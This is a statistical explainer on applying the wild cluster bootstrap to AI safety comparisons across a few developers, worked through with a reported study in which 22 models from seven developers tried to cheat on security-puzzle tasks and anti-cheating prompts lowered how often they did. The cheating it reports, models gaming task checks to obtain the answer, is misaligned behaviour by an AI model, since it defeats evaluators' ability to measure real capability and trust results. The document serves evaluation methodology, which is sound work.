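# The wild cluster bootstrap for comparing AI safety metrics across a few developers

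## Why models from one developer are not independent, and how the wild cluster bootstrap tests a difference

The wild cluster bootstrap is a statistical test for data grouped into a few clusters. It tests a regression coefficient, such as the effect of a treatment on an outcome, and allows observations within a cluster to be correlated in any way. Economists devised it for data on people within states, pupils within schools and workers within firms. Canay, Santos and Shaikh, in *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters*, call it arguably the most popular method for such settings and cite published applications with five to nineteen clusters.

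Comparisons of AI safety have the same structure. An evaluator measures how often models cheat on tasks, deceive a user or help with a dangerous request, and wants to know whether a training method lowers that rate, or whether one company's models do better than another's. The models come from a few developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each of which has released several, so the evaluator may have tens of thousands of test runs on thirty models from six developers. Whether a difference is statistically significant depends heavily on which of these numbers is used as the sample size, and the right sample size is usually much closer to six than to thirty.

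### Runs, tasks, models, developers

The raw data of a safety comparison have one row per run: a model attempts a task once, and a grader records whether the bad behaviour occurred. Runs sit within tasks, since evaluators usually repeat each task several times. Tasks sit within models, and models within developers. (Strictly, every model tends to get the same tasks, so a task that tempts all models raises everyone's rate. That common part drops out of a comparison between developers who face the same tasks. What stays is the way a particular model reacts to a particular task.)

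Different models from one developer resemble each other, as repeated runs of one task by one model do, though the resemblance is easier to overlook. The models often share a base model, large parts of the training data, or a recipe for the later stages of training, in which the developer rewards some behaviours and discourages others. Suppose a developer's data contain many examples of programs that pass a test by gaming it. Every model trained on those data may pick up the habit, and a regression that does not account for the data will put the habit into the error term of all of them. This does not establish how large the correlation is for any given metric. Refusal rates, which a written policy may set for a whole product line, probably move together more than an odd failure that comes from a single training run. But an analyst who treats the models as independent assumes a correlation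 of zero, which would be surprising.

A small formula gives the cost of that assumption. Take the simplest quantity, the average rate of bad behaviour over G developers with M models each, where every model attempts T tasks R times. Let developers differ from one another with variance σ²_D, models of one developer with variance σ²_M, one model's results on different tasks with variance σ²_T, and repeated runs of a task with variance σ²_R. The variance of the average is

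σ²_D / G + σ²_M / (G·M) + σ²_T / (G·M·T) + σ²_R / (G·M·T·R).

Adding runs shrinks only the last term, and adding models from the same developers does not shrink the first. In an invented example, six developers have five models each, every model is run ten times on each of 100 tasks, and the standard deviations for the four levels are 10, 10, 20 and 40 percentage points. The terms are then 16.7, 3.3, 0.13 and 0.05, and the standard error of the average, the square root of their sum, is 4.5 points. Treating all 30,000 runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.27 points. Averaging each model's runs first, then treating the thirty models as independent, would give 2.6 points, which is still too small by a factor of 1.7.

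Economists know the general version of this as the Moulton factor, after Brent Moulton. As MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give it for clusters of equal size M, the true variance exceeds the naive one by a factor of

1 + (M − 1)·ρ,

where ρ is the correlation, within a cluster, of each observation's contribution to the estimate. In the invented example ρ is about 0.49 between models, so the factor is 2.9 and its square root is the 1.7 above. The factor grows with the size of the cluster, so a tiny correlation does great damage when each cluster holds thousands of runs.

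For a regression coefficient, ρ depends on the regressor as well as on the errors. If the regressor is "made by developer A", it takes one value for all of a developer's models, so the full correlation of the errors counts towards ρ. If the evaluator instead tries an intervention on every model and compares each model's behaviour with and without it, the developer's general level cancels out. The models' responses to the intervention can still be correlated, because shared training can make a developer's models respond alike.

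### Cluster-robust standard errors, and why they fail with few developers

The usual repair is to compute the standard error from the clusters. Write the regression as y = β₀ + β₁x + u, where y is the outcome, x the variable under test and u the error. Fit it, and take the residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted values. Multiply each residual by its value of x, measured from the mean of x, and add up the products within each developer to get one number per developer, s₁ to s_G. The square of the cluster-robust standard error of β₁ is then

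c · (s₁² + … + s_G²) / (Σx²)², with c = G(N − 1) / ((G − 1)(N − k)),

where N is the number of observations, k the number of coefficients, and x again stands for the deviation from its mean. Adding before squaring is the whole trick. The square of a developer's sum contains the product of every pair of its observations, so any pattern of correlation within the developer enters the estimate without anyone having to model it. Products of observations from different developers never enter. MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, calls the assumption behind this omission crucial: if errors are correlated between clusters, all the methods in this family fail, however large the sample.

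When the developers are equally large and the coefficient is the average of one effect per developer, d₁ to d_G with mean d̄, the formula simplifies to Σ(d_g − d̄)² / (G(G − 1)), the textbook formula for the estimated variance of the mean of G numbers. The 30,000 runs affect it only by making each d_g more precise.

Clustered standard errors are routine in economics, and by MacKinnon's count about half of the articles in the *American Economic Review* between 2021 and 2025 mention them. They are justified by a result about what happens as the number of clusters grows without limit, and they have two problems when there are few clusters. First, the regression is fitted to the data, so its residuals tend to be smaller than the true errors and the standard error comes out too low. In Gábor Kézdi's simulations with ten clusters, it was 9 to 16 per cent too low before any correction. Second, with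 six clusters, even an unbiased variance estimate is very noisy because it comes from only six squared numbers. Sometimes the standard error is far too small by chance, which inflates the ratio of the estimate to its standard error and leads the analyst to declare a finding. The usual threshold of 1.96 does not account for this noise, but a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom partly does, raising the threshold to 2.57 for six clusters.

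MacKinnon rejects the old rule of thumb that 42 clusters are enough as a severe over-simplification. Clusters that differ a lot in size or in their regressors can make inference unreliable even when there are many more than 42.

An analyst can get more clusters by grouping models into families that share a base model or recipe, rather than by developer. This is valid only if families from the same developer are independent of each other. If they are not, the analysis still treats some related models as independent, which is a milder form of the original error. If they are independent, clustering by developer makes the formula estimate many covariances that are actually zero, and it estimates them badly.

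The standard demonstration of the problem is a set of simulations by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (2007 working paper; journal version 2008). They generated data in which the true coefficient was 1 and tested the hypothesis that it was 1, so every rejection was a false alarm. Each dataset had between 5 and 30 clusters of 30 observations. The regressor and the error were each the sum of two standard normal draws, one shared by the whole cluster and one specific to each observation, so each had a within-cluster correlation of 0.5. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of clusters and counted how often a test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis.

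Tests that ignored the clusters falsely rejected the null hypothesis in 43 to 50% of the datasets. The Moulton factor predicts a similar rate. The product of the two correlations is 0.25, so the factor is 1 + 29 × 0.25 = 8.25, and the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √8.25 ≈ 2.9. A nominal 5% test should then reject falsely about half the time. With cluster-robust standard errors and the 1.96 threshold, the false rejection rate was much lower but still too high, at 19.5% with five clusters, 13.2% with ten and 6.9% with thirty.

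### The procedure

A bootstrap replaces the theoretical threshold with one the analyst makes from the data. The idea is to build many artificial datasets in which the null hypothesis (here, that β₁ is zero) is true by construction, compute the test statistic in each, and see how the real statistic ranks among them. In the form that Cameron and colleagues recommend, the wild cluster bootstrap goes like this:

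1. Fit the full regression to the real data and divide the estimate of β₁ by its cluster-robust standard error. Call the result t.
2. Fit the regression again with β₁ forced to zero, and keep the fitted values and the residuals.
3. Toss a coin for each developer. On heads, leave all of that developer's residuals alone; on tails, reverse the sign of every one of them. Add the residuals back to the fitted values from step 2. This makes a new set of outcomes, with the regressors unchanged.
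4. Fit the full regression to the new outcomes and compute the same ratio, t*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, 999 being a common choice. With few developers, go through all 2^G combinations of signs instead.
6. The p-value is the share of the t* that are at least as large as t in absolute value.

The multipliers +1 and −1, drawn with equal probability, are called Rademacher weights. Because one coin flip sets the sign for all of a developer's models, two models that erred in the same direction in the real data still err in the same direction in every artificial dataset, which preserves the correlation within the developer. Separate flips make the developers independent of each other. With few clusters, the method relies on sign symmetry, meaning that if the intervention does nothing, a developer's contribution to the estimate is as likely to be +20 as −20. It also relies on the clusters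 having similar regressors, a condition that *Randomization Inference* (2024) describes as rather restrictive. The word "wild" comes from Wolfgang Härdle and Enno Mammen, who remarked in 1993 that the method is, in effect, an attempt to reconstruct the distribution of each residual from a single observation.

On the simulated data, the false alarms came down to roughly where they should be:

| Test at the 5% level | 5 clusters | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
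|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All observations treated as independent | 42.6% | 47.9% | 48.9% | 49.0% | 50.4% | 47.2% |
| Cluster-robust standard error, threshold 1.96 | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 5.4% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |

With 1,000 repetitions, differences of about a percentage point in the bottom row are noise. Cameron and colleagues summarise the gain as a fall in the rejection rate from about 10% to the nominal 5%. The gain held when they made the size of the errors depend on the regressor and, slightly less well, when they added imaginary changes in state law to real American wage data. With six states in that data, the cluster-robust test rejected in 10.9% of trials and the bootstrap in 6.7%. A rival bootstrap that redraws whole clusters, including their regressors, failed because with six states some redrawn samples had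 only one state with the law, or only one without it. The wild bootstrap avoids this problem because it keeps the regressors fixed.

The 5.4% figure for five clusters is the least trustworthy number in the table, even though it did the most to make the method look suitable for very small numbers of groups. A small example shows why it is less trustworthy than the others.

### Six developers

Suppose an evaluator tries an intervention, say an added instruction not to exploit flaws in the grading, on the models of six equally large developers. Half the runs at each developer include the instruction. The rate of bad behaviour changes by

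−30, −26, −22, −18, −9 and +3 percentage points.

The average change is −17 points, and the sum, which is easier to work with, is −102. Five of the six developers improved, most of them by a lot.

The regression has an intercept for each developer and one coefficient for the instruction. With clusters of equal size, that coefficient is the average of the six changes. Forcing the coefficient to zero leaves each developer's whole change in the residuals, and reversing the signs of a developer's residuals turns a change of −30 into +30. The bootstrap therefore reduces to counting how many of the 64 ways to put plus or minus signs in front of 30, 26, 22, 18, 9 and 3 give a sum of at least 102 in absolute value.

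If all six have the same sign, the sum is 108 or −108. If only the 3 differs from the rest, it is 102 or −102, and the real data are one of these two cases. If only the 9 differs, the sum is already down to 90, and every other pattern falls short as well. That makes four patterns out of 64, and

p = 4/64 = 0.0625.

The test does not reject at the 5% level. If the last figure were −3 instead of +3, the average change would be −18 instead of −17, and the test would reject. The sum would be −108, and only reversing all the signs would give another sum as large in absolute value, so p = 2/64 = 0.031.

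A small reversal has this much effect because the p-value moves in steps of 2/64. The two most extreme patterns are always the ones in which all developers' changes have the same sign. If the real data contain any reversal, at least four patterns are as extreme as the data or more so, and the p-value is at least 4/64, or about 0.063. With six equally large developers, the 5% test therefore rejects if and only if all six changes point the same way. The sizes of the changes don't matter, so six reductions of one point each would also give 0.031.

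This can be a problem in practice, because the sign of a small change is often a matter of luck. With 300 runs in each arm and a rate of bad behaviour around 30%, the change at a single developer has a standard error of nearly four percentage points from the runs alone, so +3 and −3 are hardly distinguishable. More runs at that developer would help in this case, but a seventh developer would help more. If the seventh developer has a change of −20, the single reversal among the original six still adds two patterns to the numerator, but there are now 128 patterns in total, so p = 4/128 = 0.031.

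*Fast and Wild* (Roodman, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2018) describes how to get a confidence interval by inverting the test, which means keeping every hypothetical average effect that the test would not reject. For the six developers, the test rejects a hypothetical effect at the 5% level only if all six changes lie on the same side of it. The interval therefore runs from the lowest change, −30, to the highest, +3.

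### Restricted and unrestricted, studentized and unstudentized

The procedure above is the restricted version, because its residuals come from a regression with the null hypothesis imposed. The unrestricted version skips step 2 and uses the fitted values and residuals of the full regression. The true effect in its artificial datasets equals the original estimate, here −17, so the analyst computes each t* from the difference between the new estimate and −17. Either version can use a studentized statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, with the standard error recomputed in every artificial dataset, or an unstudentized statistic, which is the estimate alone.

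All four combinations are easy to compute for the six developers. In the unrestricted version, the residuals are the deviations from the average: −13, −9, −5, −1, +8 and +20.

| p-value for the six developers | Studentized | Unstudentized |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Unrestricted | 0.031 | 0 |

The two entries in the restricted row are equal because changing signs leaves the sum of the squared changes at 2,474. The standard error then depends only on the total, and a larger total always goes with a larger ratio. This holds for equally large developers and a plain average, but in other regressions the studentized and unstudentized forms can disagree. The unrestricted row shows the danger of leaving out the null hypothesis. Its residuals can never add up to more than 56, so no pattern reaches 102, and the unstudentized p-value is zero. Studentizing partly corrects this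 but still gives a "significant" result that the restricted version does not confirm.

Roodman and colleagues recommend the restricted version as the default. They argue that because a p-value is computed assuming the null hypothesis holds, the artificial data should satisfy that hypothesis too. They keep the unrestricted version as a check, since a wide gap between the two p-values is a sign that neither may be reliable. Canay and colleagues' proof that the test can work with a small, fixed number of clusters requires restricted residuals and Rademacher weights.

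Whether theory favors studentizing depends on the number of clusters. As that number grows, studentizing makes the false-alarm rate approach 5% faster, which is why Cameron and colleagues chose the studentized form. With a small, fixed number of clusters, the unstudentized form has the stronger guarantee. Under the conditions of Canay and colleagues, and with many observations per cluster, its false-alarm rate does not exceed the nominal level, while the studentized form's may exceed it by up to 1/2^(G−1), where G is the number of clusters. That bound is about three percentage points for six developers and less than one for eight. The actual excess was smaller in Canay and colleagues' simulations.

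### The smallest possible p-value

In the restricted version, the sign pattern with every coin on heads reproduces the real data, and the pattern with every coin on tails gives the same statistic with the opposite sign. At least two of the 2^G patterns are therefore always as extreme as the real data, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/2^G.

| Developers (G) | Sign patterns | Smallest possible p-value |
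|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |

A two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six clusters, which here are developers. With five, it cannot reject the null hypothesis even if an intervention eliminates the bad behaviour at all of them. A one-sided test halves the smallest possible p-value, so five developers are enough, provided the evaluator chose the direction before seeing the results.

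Cameron and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 5.4% with five clusters, although the correct rate is zero. Webb (2014), in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors*, attributes the figure to ties. The simulations drew 399 patterns at random from only 32 possible ones, so the real statistic appeared repeatedly among the artificial ones. Whether the test rejected then depended on which patterns were drawn and on where the analyst ranked the real statistic among its ties. Webb instead used all 32 patterns on each of 50,000 simulated datasets. The test rejected in 0.0% of them when ties counted against rejection and in 11.8% when ties counted in favour. Webb called the good result for five clusters "deceivingly reliable". The gap between the two ways of counting narrows quickly, to 5.9% against 9.5% with six clusters and 5.8% against 6.0% with ten.

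Roodman and colleagues note that boottest, their widely used program for the statistics package Stata, counts only artificial statistics strictly larger than the real one, leaving out ties. By that rule the six developers give a p-value of 2/64 = 0.031 instead of 0.0625, and six changes that all point the same way give a p-value of zero. The treatment of ties therefore decides whether the six-developer result is significant at the 5% level, and few readers of a safety comparison would think to ask about it. The table of smallest p-values counts ties against rejection, which is the cautious choice.

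Webb's remedy is to draw each cluster's multiplier from six values, ±√(1/2), ±1 and ±√(3/2), instead of just ±1. With five clusters, this raises the number of patterns from 32 to 7,776 and nearly eliminates the floor on the p-value. In Webb's five-cluster simulations, this version gave false alarms 7.0% of the time, against 9.7% for cluster-robust standard errors with the t distribution. In an application to tax credits for graduates in four Canadian provinces, the ±1 multipliers could only place the p-value for the share of university graduates between 0 and 0.125, while the six-value multipliers put it at about 0.042.

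A significant result obtained this way from four or five developers deserves some suspicion, because the extra patterns add no new developers. They only scale each developer's residuals up by 22% or down by 29%, and sign symmetry gives no reason to think the scaled values are as likely as the observed ones. Canay and colleagues point out that their guarantee for small numbers of clusters does not extend to these weights.

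## One intervention tried on every developer's models

A real experiment closely resembles the invented comparison of six developers. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test by researchers at the AI security company Dreadnode of whether a written instruction stops models from cheating. They gave 22 models from seven developers the same 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles that a model solves by finding a hidden string. Each model attempted each task once under each of three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before its task). The baseline prompt did not mention cheating, the standard prompt told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the severe prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would count as a failure. The researchers audited all 1,518 runs with a language-model judge and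 a pattern-matching program, and a human reviewed the cases still in dispute.

The main measure is the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat, whether or not it succeeded. This share fell from 33.0% at baseline to 18.6% under the standard prompt and 8.5% under the severe one.

Kouremetis (2026), in a blog post also titled *Every Model Cheats*, wrote that the prompts backfired for four models. The full paper does not support this. It treats the small increases as noise because each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and the researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance. On attempted cheating, no model did worse under the severe prompt than at baseline. Only Google's Gemini 3 Flash did worse under the standard prompt, cheating on 16 tasks instead of 7, and that increase is not statistically significant after correcting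 for the number of models tested.

### The seven developers

Multiplying the published rates by the number of runs gives these counts:

| Developer | Models | Runs per prompt | Cheating runs, baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 138 | 61 | 27 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 69 | 23 | 12 | 6 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 92 | 30 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 69 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 2 | 46 | 17 | 2 (of 23) | 11 |
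| Zhipu | 2 | 46 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Google | 2 | 46 | 10 | 19 | 3 |

The xAI figure for the standard prompt covers one model. The other, Grok 4.20, ended most of its tasks under that prompt without doing anything, so the researchers excluded the run.

The severe prompt is the easy case. Every model has as many runs under it as at baseline, so the regression coefficient is the total change in cheating runs, −124, divided by 506, or −24.5 percentage points. The developers contribute −52, −17, −19, −11, −6, −12 and −7 to that total, which means that a developer with more models counts for more. The restricted wild cluster bootstrap puts random signs in front of these seven numbers. All seven point the same way, so only the two patterns with equal signs give a total as large as 124, and

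p = 2/128 = 0.016,

the smallest possible p-value for seven developers. Studentizing does not change it, and neither does counting every developer equally. With equal weights the average fall is 21.9 points, and inverting the test gives a 95% confidence interval from 14.5 to 31.2 points.

The standard-prompt results include only one of xAI's two Grok models, Grok 4.3, so a fair comparison uses that model alone. It went from 5 cheating runs to 2, a fall of 13 points. Comparing its standard-prompt rate with the published baseline rate for both models would give a fall of 28 points, most of it due to the missing model. With the fair comparison, the developers' contributions, in cheating runs, are −34, −11, −8, −6, −3, −12 and, for Google, +9. They add up to −65 out of 483 runs, or −13.5 points.

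The absolute values of the seven numbers add up to 83. A sign pattern gives a total of at least 65, the real total, when the numbers whose sign differs from the rest add up to 9 or less. This happens when no number differs, when 3, 6, 8 or 9 differs alone, or when 3 and 6 differ together. Each of these six cases has a mirror image, so p = 12/128 = 0.094. Weighting the developers equally gives p = 14/128 = 0.109. The studentized statistic gives p = 8/128 = 0.063, because two of the six cases have larger standard errors. None of these p-values is below 0.05.

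An analyst who used a different sample size would have reported something else entirely:

| What the test treats as independent | p, standard prompt | p, severe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Models | 0.003 | 0.000001 |
| Developers, cluster-robust standard error with t distribution | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Developers, wild cluster bootstrap, studentized | 0.063 | 0.016 |
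| Developers, wild cluster bootstrap, unstudentized | 0.094 | 0.016 |

Some of the increase from the second row to the third comes from correlation within developers, which raises the standard error for the standard prompt from 4.0 to 5.2 points. The rest comes from having only seven independent units. Cheating fell at six of the seven developers under the standard prompt, so the results don't show that it has no effect. The result also depends on a single model. If Gemini 3 Flash had cheated on 7 tasks again instead of 16, Google's change would have been zero and the unstudentized p-value would have been 4/128 = 0.031. The researchers note that this model's sessions under the standard prompt were abnormally long, which may or may not be related to the prompt.

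Kouremetis and colleagues also report that the prompts did not reduce honest performance and may have improved it, since the share of tasks solved without cheating rose from 26.1% at baseline to 34.4% under the severe prompt. The same calculation can be applied to this result. The number of honest solutions changed by +22 for Anthropic, +7 for OpenAI, 0 for Alibaba, +7 for DeepSeek, −1 for xAI, +5 for Zhipu and +2 for Google. Reversing Alibaba's zero leaves the total unchanged, and reversing xAI's −1 increases it, so four sign patterns and their mirror images match or exceed the real total in size, and p = 8/128 = 0.063. The data fit an improvement well, but the one lost task at xAI and the lack of change at Alibaba keep p above the 5% threshold.

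### What the regressors must look like

Most theory for the wild cluster bootstrap lets the number of clusters grow without limit. For instance, *Validity of Wild Bootstrap Inference with Clustered Errors* (Djogbenou, MacKinnon and Nielsen, 2017) states how fast each cluster may grow as the number of clusters tends to infinity. This theory is little help with seven developers. Canay and colleagues instead hold the number of clusters fixed and let the number of observations in each cluster grow. In 2024, *Randomization Inference* identified no other analysis of this kind.

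Let x be the variable under test, u the error, and x̃ the part of x that remains after a regression of x on the control variables in the full data. Besides some standard requirements that make the regression well behaved, the conditions are these:

- **Assumption 2(i).** Add up x̃·u over all the runs of developer g and call the sum s_g. Divided by the square root of the developer's number of runs, it tends to a normal variable with mean zero, and these variables are independent across developers. Their variances may differ.
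- **Assumption 2(ii).** Each developer keeps a share of the runs that does not shrink to zero. Developers can differ in size, though not wildly.
- **Assumption 2(iii).** The average of x̃² within each developer tends to a positive number. When several variables are under test together, each developer has a matrix of such averages, and these matrices must be proportional to one another.
- **Assumption 2(iv).** The controls predict x in the same way within each developer as they do in the full data.

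The last two conditions often fail in observational data, but they hold by construction in an experiment that gives every model every prompt. Let x be 1 for the severe prompt and 0 for the baseline. Half of each developer's runs have x = 1, so the predicted value of x is ½ whether it is estimated from the full data or from one developer's data, which satisfies 2(iv). The remainder x̃ = x − ½ is +½ or −½ in every run, so x̃² averages ¼ at every developer, which satisfies 2(iii). Adding an intercept for each developer, model or task makes no difference, because each developer, model and task also has half its runs under each prompt.

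Excluding only Grok 4.20's standard run would break the balance. xAI would have two models in the baseline data and one in the standard data, so x would have a mean of ⅓ at xAI and ½ elsewhere. Separate developer intercepts would restore 2(iv), but the mix of models would still change between the baseline and standard data. Dropping Grok 4.20's baseline run as well, as in the calculation above, fixes both problems.

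Giving each cluster its own intercept matters more when the average of x differs between clusters. Canay and colleagues simulated such data and tested a true null hypothesis at the 10% level. With an intercept for each cluster, the unstudentized test rejected in 9.3 to 9.9% of datasets with five to eight clusters of 50 observations. With one common intercept, it rejected in 12.5 to 14.5%. The studentized test was less affected, rejecting in 9.8 to 10.8% with the common intercept.

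### How far the size can be off

Canay and colleagues' limits on false alarms, mentioned earlier, rest on these conditions, and they come with a lower bound too. Write α for the nominal level. Theorem 1 places the size of the unstudentized test between α − 1/2^(G−1) and α, and Theorem 3 places that of the studentized test between α − 1/2^(G−1) and α + 1/2^(G−1). At the 5% level this gives:

| Developers (G) | Unstudentized, lowest | Unstudentized, highest | Studentized, highest |
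|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 11.3% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 5% | 8.1% |
| 7 | 3.4% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 4.2% | 5% | 5.8% |

In the limit of many runs, counting the sign patterns gives the exact size of the unstudentized test. It is zero for five developers, 3.1% for six and 4.7% for seven or eight. Staying under 5% reduces the test's power, but only slightly with seven or more developers.

The upper bound on the studentized test's false rejection rate is high with five or six developers, but it is probably pessimistic. Canay and colleagues ran the test at the 12.5% level with four clusters, where the bound is 25%, and found false rejections in about 15% of datasets. An analyst who wants a guarantee can subtract 1/2^(G−1) from the 5% threshold. With seven developers, the corrected threshold is 3.4%, and the p-value of 0.016 for the severe prompt is still below that. With six, the corrected threshold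 is 1.9%, which is below the smallest possible p-value, so the corrected test could never reject.

### Why reversing signs works

With a fixed number of developers, the bootstrap distribution does not converge to the true distribution of the estimate, however many runs there are, so the usual justification for a bootstrap does not apply. Canay and colleagues instead justify the wild cluster bootstrap with an argument about symmetry.

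If the null hypothesis is true, the estimated coefficient is a constant times s₁ + … + s_G. An artificial estimate is the same constant times a similar sum, with a random sign on each developer's term. Its terms differ slightly from the true s_g because the analyst cannot observe the errors u, so the bootstrap uses the residuals from the restricted regression instead. The residuals differ from the errors because the coefficients of the controls are estimated. Under Assumption 2(iv), the effect of this difference vanishes as the number of runs grows. Under 2(iii), so does the effect of the error in estimating any other coefficients under test.

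The remaining variables are independent and normal with mean zero. Each is as likely to take a value as its negative, so reversing the signs of some of them doesn't change their joint distribution. The real data are then one of 2^G equally likely sign patterns, and the probability that their statistic ranks in the top 5% is at most 5%. Statisticians call this a randomization test based on sign changes.

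In the Dreadnode design, x̃ is +½ as often as −½ within each developer and within each task. Any estimated intercept is therefore multiplied by numbers that add up to zero, so the bootstrap terms equal the true s_g exactly. The test's size is at most 5% with any number of runs, provided that the developers' changes are independent and each is symmetric around zero.

This is useful because a normal limit is hard to defend here. Google contributes 46 runs per prompt but only two models. If a model's runs all shift together in response to a prompt, the 46 runs amount to little more than two draws, too few to rely on their average being close to normal. Symmetry is easier to justify. If the prompt has no effect on any model, a developer's baseline and severe-prompt runs come from the same distribution. Swapping the two labels turns a change of +20 into −20, so both changes are equally likely.

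The justification fails if something else changed along with the prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested during a period of rapid model updates, so a developer could have altered a model between conditions. An update at one developer would distort one of the seven changes. A judge that graded transcripts more leniently when they contained an anti-cheating instruction would be a worse problem, because it would shift all seven in the same direction. The bootstrap cannot distinguish that shift from an effect of the prompt.

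*Standardized Sign-Flipping Score Tests for Fixed Effects in Multivariate Clustered Data* (Andreella and Finos, 2026) studies a test that randomly flips the sign of each cluster's contribution to the score, which is the slope of the fitting criterion at the null hypothesis. The paper proves that the restricted wild cluster bootstrap on the unstudentized coefficient gives the same p-value as this test in any dataset, as long as both use the same signs and treat ties alike. This is because the bootstrap coefficient minus its hypothesised value equals the flipped score divided by a positive constant, so the two statistics rank every sign pattern identically.

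Andreella and Finos also find a small flaw in both tests. After a sign flip, the controls absorb part of the flipped contributions, which makes the artificial statistics slightly too small, so the real one looks slightly too extreme. Their corrected test divides each artificial statistic by a factor that compensates for the loss, and its p-value is never lower than the uncorrected one. With normal errors and a correctly specified covariance, the correction reduces the error in the test's size from order 1/G to order 1/G^1.5 as the number of clusters G grows. The Dreadnode data don't need the correction because x̃ sums to zero within every developer and task. The intercepts therefore absorb nothing after a flip, and the corrected and uncorrected tests are identical.

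### Which weights to use

Econometricians disagree about which multipliers to use when clusters are few. MacKinnon and colleagues say +1 and −1 are usually the best choice in practice. But *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) recommends a distribution with more values, such as Webb's six-point weights, for fewer than about 12 clusters. Canay and colleagues advise using +1 and −1 when clusters are few, because their guarantee covers only those multipliers, and they warn against alternatives such as Enno Mammen's weights.

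Mammen's weights take two unequal values, about −0.62 with probability 72% and 1.62 with probability 28%. They can reproduce the skewness of the errors, which is an advantage in large samples. Canay and colleagues included them in their simulations, in which the regressor conditions held, and again tested a true null hypothesis at the 10% level:

| Weights and statistic | 4 clusters | 5 | 6 | 8 |
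|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1, unstudentized | 6.5% | 9.9% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| ±1, studentized | 7.4% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| Mammen, unstudentized | 15.4% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Mammen, studentized | 6.1% | 6.3% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| Mammen, studentized, equal tails | 25.0% | 25.7% | 24.3% | 22.0% |

These rates come from 5,000 datasets with 50 observations per cluster. The last row uses a version of the test that puts half of the 10% in each tail instead of ranking absolute values. Mammen's weights reject too often, too rarely or far too often, depending on a choice that many analysts would leave to their software. The one version that does not over-reject has less power than the ±1 weights. With five clusters, it detected a real effect in 19% of datasets, compared with 34% for the ±1 weights.

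Canay and colleagues did not simulate Webb's weights, so these failures may not apply to them. Webb's weights take six values that are symmetric around zero, and their fourth moment is 7/6, close to the 1 of the ±1 weights. Mammen's weights are skewed and have a fourth moment of 2. In simulations by Andreella and Finos with ten clusters of 100 to 200 observations, Webb's weights and the ±1 weights both kept the false-alarm rate near 5%.

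With five developers, though, the unstudentized test with six-point weights can reject a true null hypothesis too often. Suppose each developer's change is +10 or −10 points with equal probability, so the null hypothesis and sign symmetry both hold. All five changes have the same sign in 2 of 32 cases, or 6.25% of the time. In those cases, 194 of the test's 7,776 weight patterns give totals at least as large in absolute value as the real total of ±50, so p is just under 0.025. An analyst working at the 2.5% level would therefore reject a true hypothesis 6.25% of the time, two and a half times as often as intended.

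The dispute hardly matters for the seven developers in the Dreadnode study, because the ±1 weights allow p-values in steps of 0.016, which is coarse but sufficient for a test at the 5% level.

### When developers respond differently

Under the severe prompt, cheating fell by 38 points in Anthropic's models and by 13 in xAI's. Some of that gap is noise, but the effect probably isn't exactly the same for every developer's models. Any such difference affects how to interpret a rejection of the null hypothesis.

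Canay and colleagues take up the problem in their Example 2. Suppose developer g has its own true effect β_g and the analyst tests the average. The difference between β_g and the average then becomes part of that developer's error. It is the same in every run, so more runs do not average it away, and s_g divided by the square root of the number of runs grows without limit instead of tending to a normal variable. Assumption 2(i) therefore fails unless all the effects are equal. Canay and colleagues point out that rival methods for a few large clusters also need equal effects to test the average.

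The safest null hypothesis is therefore that the prompt has no effect at any developer. Every β_g is then zero, the assumption holds, and the exchange of labels guarantees symmetry. For the severe prompt, p = 0.016 is good evidence against this hypothesis, but rejecting it shows only that the prompt changes cheating at one or more developers.

Evaluators usually want to conclude more broadly that the prompt reduces cheating on average across developers like these. That requires treating the seven as draws from a larger population and assuming that the developers' changes, including both true effects and noise, are symmetric around their average. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) relies on a similar assumption for a related problem, where a few units are treated and many are not. Each treated unit's estimate converges to its own effect plus its own error, and a sign-change test of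 the average effect has the right size if the distribution of this sum is symmetric. When the untreated group is large, that test, too, is equivalent to a wild bootstrap with the null imposed, under suitable conditions.

Symmetry of effects is a much stronger assumption than symmetry of noise, and a prompt that occasionally backfires would violate it. For example, an instruction might lower cheating by 4 points at nine developers out of ten and raise it by 36 points at the tenth, for an average effect of zero. An evaluator who samples seven developers at random has a 0.9⁷ = 48% chance of drawing none where the instruction backfires. All seven changes are then negative, and if noise is small, the 5% test rejects and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the instruction reduces cheating on average.

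The severe-prompt data show no sign of a backfire of this kind, but seven developers without one are weak evidence that it is rare. If one developer in ten had models that backfired, almost half of all samples of seven developers would include none of them. Google's 20-point increase under the standard prompt may be a fluke of a single run, and repeating that run would be an easy way to check.

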